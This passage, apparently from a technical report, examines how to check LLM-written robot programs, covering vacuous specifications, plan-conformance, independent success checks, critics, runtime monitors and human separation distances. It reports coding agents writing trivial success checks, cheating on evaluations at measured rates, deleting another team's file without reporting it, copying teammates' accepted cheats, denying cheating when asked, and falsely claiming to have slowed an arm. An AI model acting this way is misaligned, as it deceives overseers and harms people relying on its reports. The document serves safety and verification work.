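The best controller could also get stuck. In one case outside the range of targets that the proofs covered, it had to roll a slab down to 2 mm and reached 5.400015 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm slightly exceeded the mill's maximum reduction of 3.4 mm, so the controller skipped its finishing step and requested a reduction of 0.5 mm instead. The simulator ignored the request because it was below the 1 mm minimum, so the slab's thickness didn't change and the controller repeated the request until time ran out.

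None of the 11 requirements covered progress. Siboni and colleagues suggest adding one requiring the controller to request a reduction of at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill permits a 1 mm reduction.

A robot supervisor decides what a robot does after each action succeeds or fails. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) used software to derive supervisors directly from formal specifications. Some specifications produced supervisors that were formally correct but could enter loops from which they never reached the goal.

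A robot can satisfy its specification without doing its task, because specifications often take the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the robot reaches its goal". Suppose a robot has to fetch bread from a fridge, and the specification assumes that the fridge door eventually opens. If the robot holds the door shut, the assumption is false, so the robot satisfies the specification without fetching the bread. Conner and colleagues therefore check each finished supervisor for dead ends and loops that can't lead to the goal, and don't build a robot program from any supervisor that has either.

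### Gathering missing facts first

A check can't confirm that a drawer is unlocked if the robot has never tried to open it. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with NeSyRo, a system that lets the robot investigate before it commits to a task.

The language model first writes a task specification and a program. Z3 checks the program against the specification and returns any violations for the model to fix. NeSyRo then goes through the program's skill calls in order and scores each one:

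confidence = plausibility × feasibility

Plausibility comes from the probabilities that a small language model assigns to the call, given the situation and similar past examples. Feasibility is 1 if a PDDL planner can find a valid plan that includes the skill, given what the robot currently knows, and 0 otherwise. If the drawer might be locked, feasibility and confidence are both 0, even if plausibility is high.

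When confidence in a call is below a threshold, the model writes a short program called a probe to find the missing fact. A probe might move the camera, test a drawer or turn on a light. It goes through the same checks as the main program, so one probe may require another. The model then rewrites the call using the new information.

Ahn and colleagues tested NeSyRo on a real robot arm with some of the necessary facts missing. They compared it with Code as Policies, used alone and with CodeSift, which reviews code without running it.

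| Method | Tasks completed | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 10.6% | 53 |
| Code as Policies with CodeSift | 10.6% | 29 |
| NeSyRo | 57.5% | 7 |
| NeSyRo with all facts supplied | 68.8% | 6 |

Some failures were purely physical. Tasks that required pressing a light switch succeeded only 20% of the time, even when all the facts were available, because the arm often missed the switch.

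In simulated tests, the solver check seems to have helped much less than probing. Across four types of task and four levels of missing information, Code as Policies succeeded 36% of the time on average. Adding only a solver check raised this to 39%, while NeSyRo reached 69%. Both parts of NeSyRo's confidence score mattered. When some facts were missing, it succeeded 62% of the time, but only 44% without the planner and 37% without the plausibility score.

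Most of these tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. On long tasks with missing facts, such as what is inside a drawer, NeSyRo raised the success rate from 10% to 45%. With OpenAI's stronger o3 model, it raised the rate from 45% to 75%, so even a better programmer still needed to find the missing facts.

NeSyRo still depends on people to describe each skill's preconditions and effects. The specification is a weaker point than these descriptions because the same model writes both it and the program. If the model interprets "put the bread away" as putting it in the trash, the specification and the program will contain the same mistake, and Z3 will find no conflict between them.

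### A proof is only as good as its specification

A specification can look complete and still permit a useless program. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a task to write a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. The specification required the result to be in order, and it required a number to be in the result exactly when the number both is in the original list and appears once in the result. A program that always returns an empty list meets both requirements.

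The model returned an empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. No number appears in an empty list, so both sides of "exactly when" are false for every number, and the condition holds. Similarly, if a rule requires every loaf the robot picks up to end on the table, the robot can satisfy it by never picking one up.

Sometimes there is almost no specification to check the program against. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing system in which a model writes code in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. When they ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of short Python exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier checked properties such as termination but not whether the answer was right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined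 requirement.

The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, which partly explains the low figure. A postcondition can also be meaningful without referring to a separate definition. In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every program had to refer to such a definition, yet 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

Stronger models also struggle to write good specifications. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real software repairs. It solved 85% unaided and 95% when given a correct formal specification. It did no better than unaided when it wrote its own specification, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit. Most of the others constrained only part of the required behavior.

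A specification also has to be independent of the code it is used to check. According to *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), a model given a faulty program along with the written requirements may produce a specification that matches the fault. The faulty program would then pass the check. A robot developer could reduce this risk by having the model write the specification from the approved plan before any code exists.

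Checking that a specification is well formed doesn't help much. In the translation benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL, but most had the wrong meaning. A reviewer learns more by testing the specification on programs it should reject. Ma and colleagues require each of their reference specifications to reject the original faulty code, and they make small changes to the correct code to see whether the specification catches them. For the bread task, an engineer could remove the line that closes the fridge. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification is missing a rule.

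## When the program departs from the approved plan

Suppose a reviewer reads and approves the tree for the bread errand, including the last node, "Place bread on table". At that node, the robot executes the code stored under that name, which a coding agent may have written before the review, after it, or while the robot was already driving to the table. The reviewer has approved only the node's name, and the code may not do what the name suggests.

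### What it means for code to match a step

Code conforms to a step if, from every state that meets the step's precondition, it reaches the postcondition without breaking any rule on the way. For "Place bread on table", the parts might be:

- *P*, the precondition: the robot is at the table and holding the bread.
- *Q*, the postcondition: the bread is on the table and the gripper is empty.
- *R*, the rules: for example, the arm stays at least half a meter from people.

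A run of the code is a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. The code conforms if every run that starts with *P* true in *s*₀ eventually ends, with *Q* true in *s*ₙ and *R* true in every state.

No program for a real gripper can fully meet this definition, because the loaf may slip whatever the code does. A practical version lets the code stop safely and report failure instead of reaching *Q*. A program that never moves and always reports failure would also conform to this version, so the developer has to require a minimum success rate as well.

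"Every state" is also a demanding requirement, because *P* is true both when the table is empty and when someone has laid it for dinner with a lit candle in the middle. Tests can only sample these states. Even after 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, and that figure applies only to the kinds of table in the tests.

Code can also reach *Q* and do harm on the way. All four of these programs leave the bread on the table and the gripper empty:

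| What the code does | A rule that would forbid it |
|---|---|
| Lets go of the loaf 40 centimeters above the table | Release objects within 1 centimeter of the surface |
| Pushes a glass onto the floor to make room | Move nothing except the bread |
| Sets the loaf down against a hot pan | Keep food and packaging away from hot surfaces |
| Swings the arm past a seated child's face | Stay half a meter from people |

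The rule against moving other things is especially useful. A PDDL planner assumes that an action changes only what is listed in its effects, so a program that pushes the glass away also leaves the planner with a wrong description of the room. The rule needs some tolerance, though, or the robot would have to stop whenever it nudged a napkin.

### Departures that researchers have seen

The mildest departure is a substitution, like the trees that had a robot move and wait instead of calling an elevator. A reader can notice that in the tree, but a substitution inside a node is harder to spot. For example, if a node says "Check that the bread is fresh" and the robot can't smell, the model could write code that looks for green patches, and the wording of the plan would stay the same.

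A model can also redefine success. Chen and colleagues, who built the graph-writing system GaP, say that individual coding agents tend to "make up nonexistent skills or create trivial success metrics" so that a task counts as solved. They give no rates. A trivial measure for the bread task might look like this:

```python
def bread_is_on_table():
    return gripper_is_open()
```

The check looks correct to someone skimming the program because it has the right name and is in the right place. But it returns True as soon as the gripper opens, even if the loaf is on the floor.

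Invented skills are usually easier to catch, because a validation gate rejects unrecognized names. Instead of inventing a skill, GaP's agents can also call a tool that reports the missing capability and aborts the build. But checking names doesn't help if the agent writes the missing function itself. For example, it could write a `smell_bread()` function that always returns "fresh", which is valid Python.

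In GaP, code can also change while the graph looks the same. If an agent writes a script with the same name as one in the skill library, the agent's version replaces the library's. Agents are instructed to request approval first, but the request goes to another agent, not a person.

### A valid graph with no plan in it

An agent can follow every rule about its plan and still leave the plan almost empty. Mishra, Degirmenci and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *TAMPAgent*, where they adapted GaP as a comparison for their own system. They ran the adapted version in simulated homes on an RB-Y1, a wheeled, two-armed robot, with GPT-6 Astra directing the work. Two helper agents wrote and reviewed graphs for the model, software validated each graph, and the robot could move only by running a validated graph.

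In the episodes that Mishra and colleagues inspected, the agent had its helpers build a single generic graph:

1. Observe the scene.
2. Run the action that the agent names.
3. Observe the scene again.

The agent then reused this graph for every action, as many as 179 times in one episode. The graph never contained the order of the steps, which existed only in the agent's conversation.

Someone who approved this graph would have approved nearly any sequence of actions. If a robot has six skills, like Salfity and colleagues' simulated robot, ten runs of the graph allow 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, skill sequences, before counting the choice of objects.

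Choosing one action at a time was a sensible way to work, and not necessarily cheating. The robot started out facing away from its target, and the agent had no description of the scene, so it couldn't have known the whole task in advance. Mishra and colleagues' version also left out GaP's simulated rehearsals, postcondition checks and skill library, which assume known objects and a fixed arm. In the original GaP, the finished graph runs without an agent, so it has to contain the whole task.

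A gate could reject any graph that leaves an action undecided until the robot runs it. That rule would reject this graph, but not one with a node called "Handle the bread" that runs two hundred lines of Python. Berenz and colleagues' greeting robot had a milder version of this problem, with half of its decision logic in Python.

### How often software agents cheat

Nobody seems to have measured how often coding agents take shortcuts like these in robot programs. The nearest figures come from tests of software agents, not robots. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the rate at which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports results from the tracker, including those for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and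 Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one test, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The postcondition held because the space was free. It would also hold if a robot made room for the bread by pushing a glass off the table.

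The choice of model clearly matters. But if even the lowest rate, 0.8%, carried over to robot code, a company that had a model write 100 programs would have about a 55% chance of getting at least one with a cheat in it. The real rate could be lower, because physical results, such as a loaf on a table, are hard to fake in front of a person. It could also be higher, because agents that test their programs in simulation can often see how the simulator scores them.

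### Measuring the result with independent code

A trivial success check does little damage if a different check determines whether the program passes. GaP provides that check through a separate agent for postconditions, so the agent writing the grasp doesn't also decide what counts as a grasp.

The published instructions undermine this separation. One passage tells the agent that writes a subgraph not to declare any postconditions, because another agent will add them. A later passage in the same prompt says that every subgraph must declare at least one, and that the software rejects any that doesn't. An agent that follows the later passage writes the conditions used to check its own work.

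Independent checks can also fail without anyone noticing. GaP's checks must use the exact object names in the scene description. If the scene lists "alphabet soup" and a check uses "soup can", the check raises an error when it runs and fails silently, according to the same instructions.

Independent measurement is often missing on real robots. GaP doesn't yet enforce its postconditions there. Mishra and colleagues' system has a similar gap when the robot picks something up. The simulator measures whether the robot is holding the object, but on the real robot, the agent looks at the camera images and says whether it is, and the planner records this as the agent's claim.

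Sensors could check, without the agent, whether the gripper is holding the loaf. A 400-gram loaf pulls down on the gripper with about 4 newtons, which some arms can detect, and fingers that have closed on a loaf stay partly open. Checking whether the bread is on the right table or whether a glass has moved is harder, because both checks depend on cameras and object-recognition software.

Developers can also test a program's success checks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) reports that human inspection and language-model judges can be unreliable at spotting cheats in software tasks. The benchmark therefore plants shortcuts whose use a program can detect. Robot testers could similarly put a second loaf on the table before the robot arrives. If the robot's program reports success while the original loaf is still in the gripper, its check only detects whether there is bread on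 a table.

### Separating the writer from the tester

Chen and colleagues separate graph writing from graph testing partly to reduce the incentive to cheat. The idea is reasonable, but their experiments don't isolate its effect. Every graph from their single-agent version failed the wiring checks, so none reached the point where cheating was possible.

The reviewing agent in Mishra and colleagues' version of GaP let the generic graph through, perhaps because the graph had no technical errors. It would be more useful to give the reviewer the human-approved plan and have it check whether each approved step appears in the graph.

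Rejecting a bad program may not be enough if other agents can still read it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with over 20,000 software agents that shared a record of their submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

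This is a problem for repair loops, which work by showing an agent what went wrong. One compromise would be to tell the agent the measured failure ("the loaf was on the floor") but withhold the code that hid it.

Asking the model that wrote the code whether it followed the plan is a weak check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that five leading models all cheated on the institute's cybersecurity tasks and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

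### Letting a planner list the constraints

TAMPAgent, the system that Mishra and colleagues built, lets the agent write code freely but limits what that code can set in motion. For the last step of the bread errand, it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent writes down the goal and what it believes about the scene, for example that the robot is holding the bread and the table is by the window.
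2. It chooses a plan from the planner's fixed set of actions, such as detect, pick and place.
3. The planner lists the constraints on the next action. For "place", the loaf must rest stably on the table, the arm must be able to reach that position with its current grasp, and the path must be free of collisions.
4. The agent writes code that calls tools, such as a motion planner, to find values that satisfy the constraints.
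5. If the tools certify every constraint, the planner grants permission for that one action. Otherwise, the arm doesn't move.
6. The robot looks at the result, and the agent updates its beliefs and plans again.

The agent can't write sensor readings, declare a constraint satisfied or change a threshold. It could still write a function like `bread_is_on_table()`, but the planner wouldn't use its result.

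Mishra and colleagues asked an agent controlling a real RB-Y1 robot to move an apple from a table into a wooden bowl. The agent first planned four steps: find the apple, pick it up, find the bowl, and put the apple in. A toy penguin hid most of the apple, so the agent wrote a new six-step plan that began with moving the penguin. Later, the tools found no position in the bowl that the arm could reach with its current grasp. The arm stayed still until the robot had driven closer.

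In simulation, all three systems used GPT-6 Astra with the same robot and tools. Each attempted nine kitchen tasks 20 times. In five of these tasks, something such as a cup or an open drawer was in the way.

| | Code as Policies | GaP, adapted | TAMPAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all nine tasks | 57.2% | 61.1% | 77.2% |
| Success, five obstructed tasks | 50% | 56% | 75% |
| Object fell or scene wrecked, obstructed tasks | 20 of 100 | 11 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
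| Ran out of time, obstructed tasks | 30 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

Most of TAMPAgent's advantage over the adapted GaP came from running out of time less often. The difference in damage, 9 episodes against 11, could easily be chance, although both did less damage than Code as Policies. Contact alone didn't end an episode, so the table doesn't count cases where the arm hit something without knocking it over. In three tasks set in a larger home, the systems each succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts.

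Certifying constraints comes much closer to checking that the program follows the plan than matching names does, but it covers only the constraints someone listed. Constraints on stability, reach and collisions would stop the robot from pushing the glass off the table, provided the camera had seen the glass, but not from setting the loaf against a hot pan. Mishra and colleagues also acknowledge that certification doesn't guarantee that the agent interprets the task correctly. If the agent wrongly takes "the table" to mean the coffee table, the tools will still certify a placement there that meets the constraints.

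TAMPAgent also has no step where a person approves the plan. The agent adopts and locks its own plans, though an operator can stop the robot at any time. If the system had human review, someone who had approved the four-step plan for the apple would also need to see the six-step plan, because they hadn't approved moving the penguin.

### Approving the code again after a change

The most direct safeguard is to cancel an approval whenever the code beneath it changes. Software can enforce this with a digest, a short string computed from a file that changes if anything in the file does. Each request to move in TAMPAgent already includes a digest of the locked plan, along with the step it belongs to. To tie a person's approval to the program as well, the digest would have to cover:

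- the plan
- the code under every node, including helper functions
- the skill library and its settings
- the version of every neural network that the program uses while it runs

If any of these items changes, the digest no longer matches and the robot will not start. This check would catch a script that replaces a library script of the same name, but it would miss a change to a model on another company's servers unless that company reports a new version.

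Repair loops make many small changes. GaP's popcorn program, for example, went through ten rounds of edits. Asking a person about each change would be tiresome and probably counterproductive, so it makes more sense to ask them to approve the final version. They should review it carefully, because an edit can remove a precaution without changing the steps of the plan, as GaP's reuse of old camera results did.

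A reviewer of the new version also needs something better than changed lines of code, because few people can tell what happens when a placement offset goes from 2 centimeters to 5. Software could run the old and new versions in the same simulated scenes and show what differs, such as the highest speed, the strongest push and every object the arm touched. A reviewer who has never programmed could then see that the new version touches the glass.

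None of this works for a system that writes new code before every action. Approving 179 actions at half a minute each would take an hour and a half, far longer than the errand itself. With such a robot, people can realistically approve only the constraints in advance, so someone has to anticipate hazards like the hot pan before the robot reaches the table.

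## Limits enforced while the robot moves

A constraint such as "stay half a meter from people" protects nobody unless something enforces it while the arm moves. The program itself may look harmless. The code for putting the bread on the table could be as short as this:

```python
move_to(0.30, 0.20, 0.10)
close_gripper()
move_to(0.30, -0.25, 0.10)
open_gripper()
```

The numbers are positions in meters, and all of them may be right. But the code doesn't show how the arm travels between them, which leaves room for several dangers:

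- **Speed.** No line sets a speed, so the arm may swing across the table as fast as its default allows.
- **Pinch points.** When the elbow folds, two links of the arm can close on someone's hand while the gripper follows a perfectly safe path.
- **Gripper direction.** If the arm moves fast in the direction its fingers point, the fingertips can stab whatever they meet.
- **Late arrivals.** A grasp that relies on an old estimate of an object's position can become unsafe when a hand enters the workspace, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

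Software can find excess speed, pinch points and a badly pointed gripper in the planned motion before the arm moves. Protecting a person who arrives after that check takes sensors and software that work during the motion.

### Reading the motion instead of the code

In *RoboCritics*, Kim, White and colleagues (2026) built five automatic checks, called critics, that examine a program's motion. The user describes a task in a chat window, GPT-4o writes a program, and the software runs it on a simulated UR3e, a small tabletop arm. The simulation records a trace of the time, joint angles, link positions and gaps between links at each step. Each critic reads the whole trace and returns "OK", "Warning" or "Error".

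| Critic | What it measures | Warning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint speed | How fast a point on each link moves | Above the recommended speed | Above the robot's maximum |
| Collision | The gap between the gripper and each object | The gap is small | They overlap |
| Pinch point | The gap between pairs of links | The gap is small | The gap is dangerously small |
| Gripper pose | How fast the gripper moves in the direction of its fingers | High score | Very high score |
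| Space usage | The volume around all the link positions | More than half the allowed workspace | Outside the workspace |

The joint-speed critic is simple enough to give almost in full:

```python
def joint_speed_critic(trace, v_warn, v_max):
    flag = "OK"
    for before, after in zip(trace, trace[1:]):
        seconds = (after.time - before.time) / 1000
        for link in after.position:
            moved = distance(before.position[link], after.position[link])
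            speed = moved / seconds
            if speed > v_max:
                return "Error"
            if speed > v_warn:
                flag = "Warning"
    return flag
```

If a point on the forearm moves 12 centimeters in 100 milliseconds, its speed is 1.2 m/s. This exceeds the recommended limit of 1 m/s, so the critic returns a warning. Despite its name, the critic measures how fast each link moves through the room, not how fast the joint turns. Link speed is more useful for anyone standing nearby, because the same joint speed moves points farther from the joint faster. When a joint turns at 3 radians per second, or about half a turn per second, a point 10 centimeters away moves at 0.3 m/s and a point 40 centimeters away moves at 1.2 m/s.

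When a critic finds a problem, the user sees a message with an explanation and a suggested remedy. For excess speed, the suggested remedy is to slow the arm's movements, with a warning that the task may take longer. When the user presses "Fix", the message goes to the language model, which rewrites the program. The user can read the new version and run it in simulation before sending it to the real arm.

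The critics can miss hazards. The collision critic checks only the gripper, so it would miss the robot's elbow hitting a jar. The simulated scene is also fixed, so it doesn't include people walking into the robot's workspace.

### Rules in the prompt compared with checks on the motion

Kim and colleagues compared external critics with a simpler approach, putting the rules in the prompt and asking the model to follow them, on three tasks with up to five attempts at each. With the rules in the prompt, the model reviewed its own code and stopped when it judged the program finished. With external critics, it received their findings after each simulated run. Each critic gave a finished program 2 points if it found no problem, 1 for a warning and 0 for an error, for a maximum total of 10.

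| Task | Score with rules in prompt | Score with external critics | Attempts with rules in prompt | Attempts with external critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Preparing breakfast | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 6.3 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

When the rules were in its prompt, the model often wrote that it had reduced the speed for safety even though the motion still broke the rules. So a model's description of its own program is poor evidence of how the arm will move.

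The size of the improvement is less certain. The critics that graded the programs had also given the feedback, so the model had in effect practiced for the evaluation. It also made about twice as many attempts, and each task had only one score. A newer model might follow written rules better than GPT-4o did.

Neither approach reliably removed pinch points. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's small set of commands. A critic can report that the elbow is folding dangerously, but the model can't do much about it if its only movement command sets the gripper's position.

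### What people did with the critics

Kim and colleagues then gave the same three tasks to 18 people aged 19 to 68, with ten minutes for each task. Nine had the critics and the Fix button, and the other nine had only the chat and the simulation.

| Task | Mean score with critics | Mean score without |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Sorting | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.6 | 3.9 |

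The difference on the breakfast task could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in safety violations, but they report scores, not the number of violations. A gain of 1.2 points is roughly equivalent to one error becoming a warning. Even with the critics, the average program lost more than 3 points, equivalent to an error and a warning together. Many people therefore finished with programs that still had known problems.

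The critics also changed how people checked their programs, though not always for the better. Participants paid most attention to collisions, speed and space. One ignored the speed warnings because they assumed the robot would work behind a barrier, and another got the task working first and treated the critics as fine-tuning. A third admitted to being "kind of lazy" and pressing the buttons that applied automatic fixes without studying the changes. Some wanted more control over these fixes because they could be too cautious. In one case, the arm got stuck trying to avoid an object it could have passed over.

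The model also took shortcuts, such as clearing a speed warning by lowering the speed setting until the warning disappeared, without trying a different movement. Slowing down is acceptable when the robot is working with a loaf of bread, but it wouldn't remove a hazard that the critics don't measure.

### Monitors that slow or stop the robot

A runtime monitor handles events that the simulated trace can't contain. During each movement, it has to repeatedly compare sensor readings with its rules and slow or stop the robot when necessary. SafeGate's monitor checks its conditions only before and after an action, so it wouldn't detect a child who runs up while the arm is swinging until the swing was over.

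The factory system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) surrounds each link of the arm with a virtual sphere, which forms a stop zone. The software recalculates the spheres every 0.1 seconds, enlarging them as the arm speeds up and shrinking them as it slows down. This protection made production take 11% longer than it would have without interventions.

Slowing down early can avoid some of the stops. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field. If *d* is the distance to the nearest person, *d*₀ the edge of the inner field and *d*₁ the edge of the outer one, the arm runs at this fraction of its normal speed between the two edges:

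*s*(*d*) = (*d* − *d*₀) / (*d*₁ − *d*₀)

If the slowdown zone runs from 0.9 to 1.9 meters, the arm moves at half speed when a person is 1.4 meters away. It stops if the person comes closer than 0.9 meters.

### A trusted controller that takes over

Some machines need a better response than a plain stop. The Simplex design pairs a complex controller that nobody fully trusts, in this case the generated program, with a simple, verified one. A switch normally passes on the complex controller's commands. It hands control to the simple controller when the robot is about to reach a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe. Engineers then have to verify the simple controller and the switch, but not the generated program.

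The difficult part is timing the handover to the simple controller. Suppose a wheeled robot drives toward a wall at 0.5 m/s, and the simple controller can brake at 0.5 m/s². The robot needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 0.25 meters to stop. If the switch checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot may travel another 5 centimeters before the handover, so the switch's threshold has to be at least 30 centimeters from the wall. If the handover came at 10 centimeters, the robot would hit the wall even though the simple controller braked correctly.

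### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function corrects the program's commands continuously, and only as much as necessary. An engineer first defines a safety margin *h*, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The controller may then use only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

where γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. In words, the margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as less of it remains. The margin therefore approaches zero without becoming negative.

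For the robot driving toward a wall, let *x* be its distance from the wall and 0.2 meters the closest it may come, so *h* = *x* − 0.2. Driving at speed *v* shrinks the margin at the same rate, which means d*h*/d*t* = −*v*. The condition becomes

*v* ≤ γ(*x* − 0.2)

If γ is 1 per second and the program always asks for 0.5 m/s, the robot behaves like this:

| Distance from the wall | Highest permitted speed | Actual speed |
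|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 |

A program that never mentions the wall therefore still slows down in time, provided the robot can change speed as fast as the rule requires. Differentiating the limit gives a required deceleration of γ*v*, which is 0.5 m/s² when the slowing begins. With γ = 10, the robot would keep going at full speed until 25 centimeters from the wall and then have to decelerate at 5 m/s². If its brakes can't do that, it will enter the forbidden zone even though the formula is right.

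Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, applied the method to people, who are harder to avoid than walls because they move. Their controller predicts how close the person would come if the arm began a worst-case stop now. The margin *h* is that distance minus 25 centimeters. They compared three controllers in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds (just over four hours), each with the same recorded human movements.

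| Controller | Laps completed | Target points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed limit on a fixed path | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 63% |
| Barrier function, with limits on leaving the path | 789 | 93% |

The conventional limit slowed the arm so much that it did little work. The arm that could leave its path freely did the most work, but it dodged so widely that it intruded on the operator's space.

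Parma and colleagues write that their framework mathematically guarantees safety. But in their recording from a real UR10e arm, *h* sometimes became negative when a person approached quickly, because the arm was still moving toward the person and couldn't reverse fast enough. The guarantee requires that a safe command always exists, and a person can approach too fast for that to be true.

When no command satisfies all the limits, the controller brakes as hard as the motors allow. This resembles the takeover in a Simplex design, but it may come too late because it begins only after the main method has failed. The calculation also missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles a second. After a miss, the controller repeats its last command. This matters little for a single cycle, since an arm moving at 1 m/s travels only 2 millimeters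 per cycle.

### How much distance a moving robot needs

A monitor that stops the robot needs to know how close a person may come. The protective separation distance is large enough for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists the terms, which add up to:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

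Here *v*ₕ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, *T*ᵣ is the system's reaction time, *T*ₛ is the time the robot takes to stop, and *B* is its braking distance. *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it, and *Z* covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves toward the person at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then stops in 0.3 seconds at constant deceleration.

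- The person keeps walking the whole time: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 meters.
- The robot continues at full speed until the system reacts: 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 meters.
- While braking, the robot averages half its speed: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 meters.

The total is 0.89 meters before any allowance for sensing. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* allows 8 centimeters for *C* and 2 centimeters for each of the two position errors. Adding these brings the total to 1.01 meters, about twice the half meter that seemed cautious in a written rule.

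The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Distance before sensing allowances |
|---|---|
| The example above | 0.89 m |
| The robot moves at 0.25 m/s, with the same deceleration | 0.31 m |
| The person moves at only 0.8 m/s | 0.57 m |
| A child runs at 3 m/s | 1.45 m |
| Reaction takes 0.15 s and stopping takes 0.5 s | 1.44 m |

Slowing the robot helps so much because it shortens the braking time, during which the person is still walking. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes a walking speed of 0.8 m/s for its small workspace, which a brisk walker would exceed.

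The last row could describe the same robot a few years later, with worn brakes and slower software. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends recalculating the distance from measured values after a robot enters service. A change to the generated program can also affect the distance if it makes the arm move faster or carry something heavier.

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the current standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, moved the separation formulas into its Annex L and made them binding. An engineer designing a real installation should take the exact terms and values from that annex.

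ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) doesn't cover the bread robot, however, because it excludes household products and the hazards of moving a robot around on a mobile platform. *Physical AI* lists a different standard, ISO 13482, for personal care robots. The stopping calculations are the same in a kitchen, but the people there include children and visitors who have had no safety training.

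Some tasks also make separation impossible. A robot that must stop whenever someone comes within 0.89 meters can't hand them a loaf. The alternative is to allow contact but limit its force and pressure. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the standard distinguishes a blow, after which the body part can move away, from clamping, in which it can't. The standard gives limits for 29 body regions. A monitor for this kind of work needs to measure force and speed as well as distance.

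### A monitor with machine-checked proofs

A monitor is also a program and can contain mistakes. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, published in November, describes a monitor written in Lean, so that the code that makes the decisions is also the code that the proofs are about. Its inputs include the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether anyone is present and whether there is an emergency signal. It turns them into one of four risk levels:

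| Risk level | Cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nobody is near, and no limit is broken | Continue |
| Warning | A person is within the warning distance, or the robot is too fast | Reduce speed |
| Danger | A person is within the stop distance, or the force is too high | Protective stop |
| Emergency | An emergency signal | Emergency stop |

If several causes apply, the most serious one determines the level. Rashid proved three main properties for every possible combination of settings and readings:

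1. The monitor never chooses an action that its policy forbids at the current risk level.
2. It lets the robot continue unrestricted only when the risk level is "safe".
3. It always chooses the mildest action that the policy permits.

These proofs are fairly easy because the code assigns one action to each risk level, but they rule out a forgotten case, and Lean would reject a later edit that broke one of the properties.

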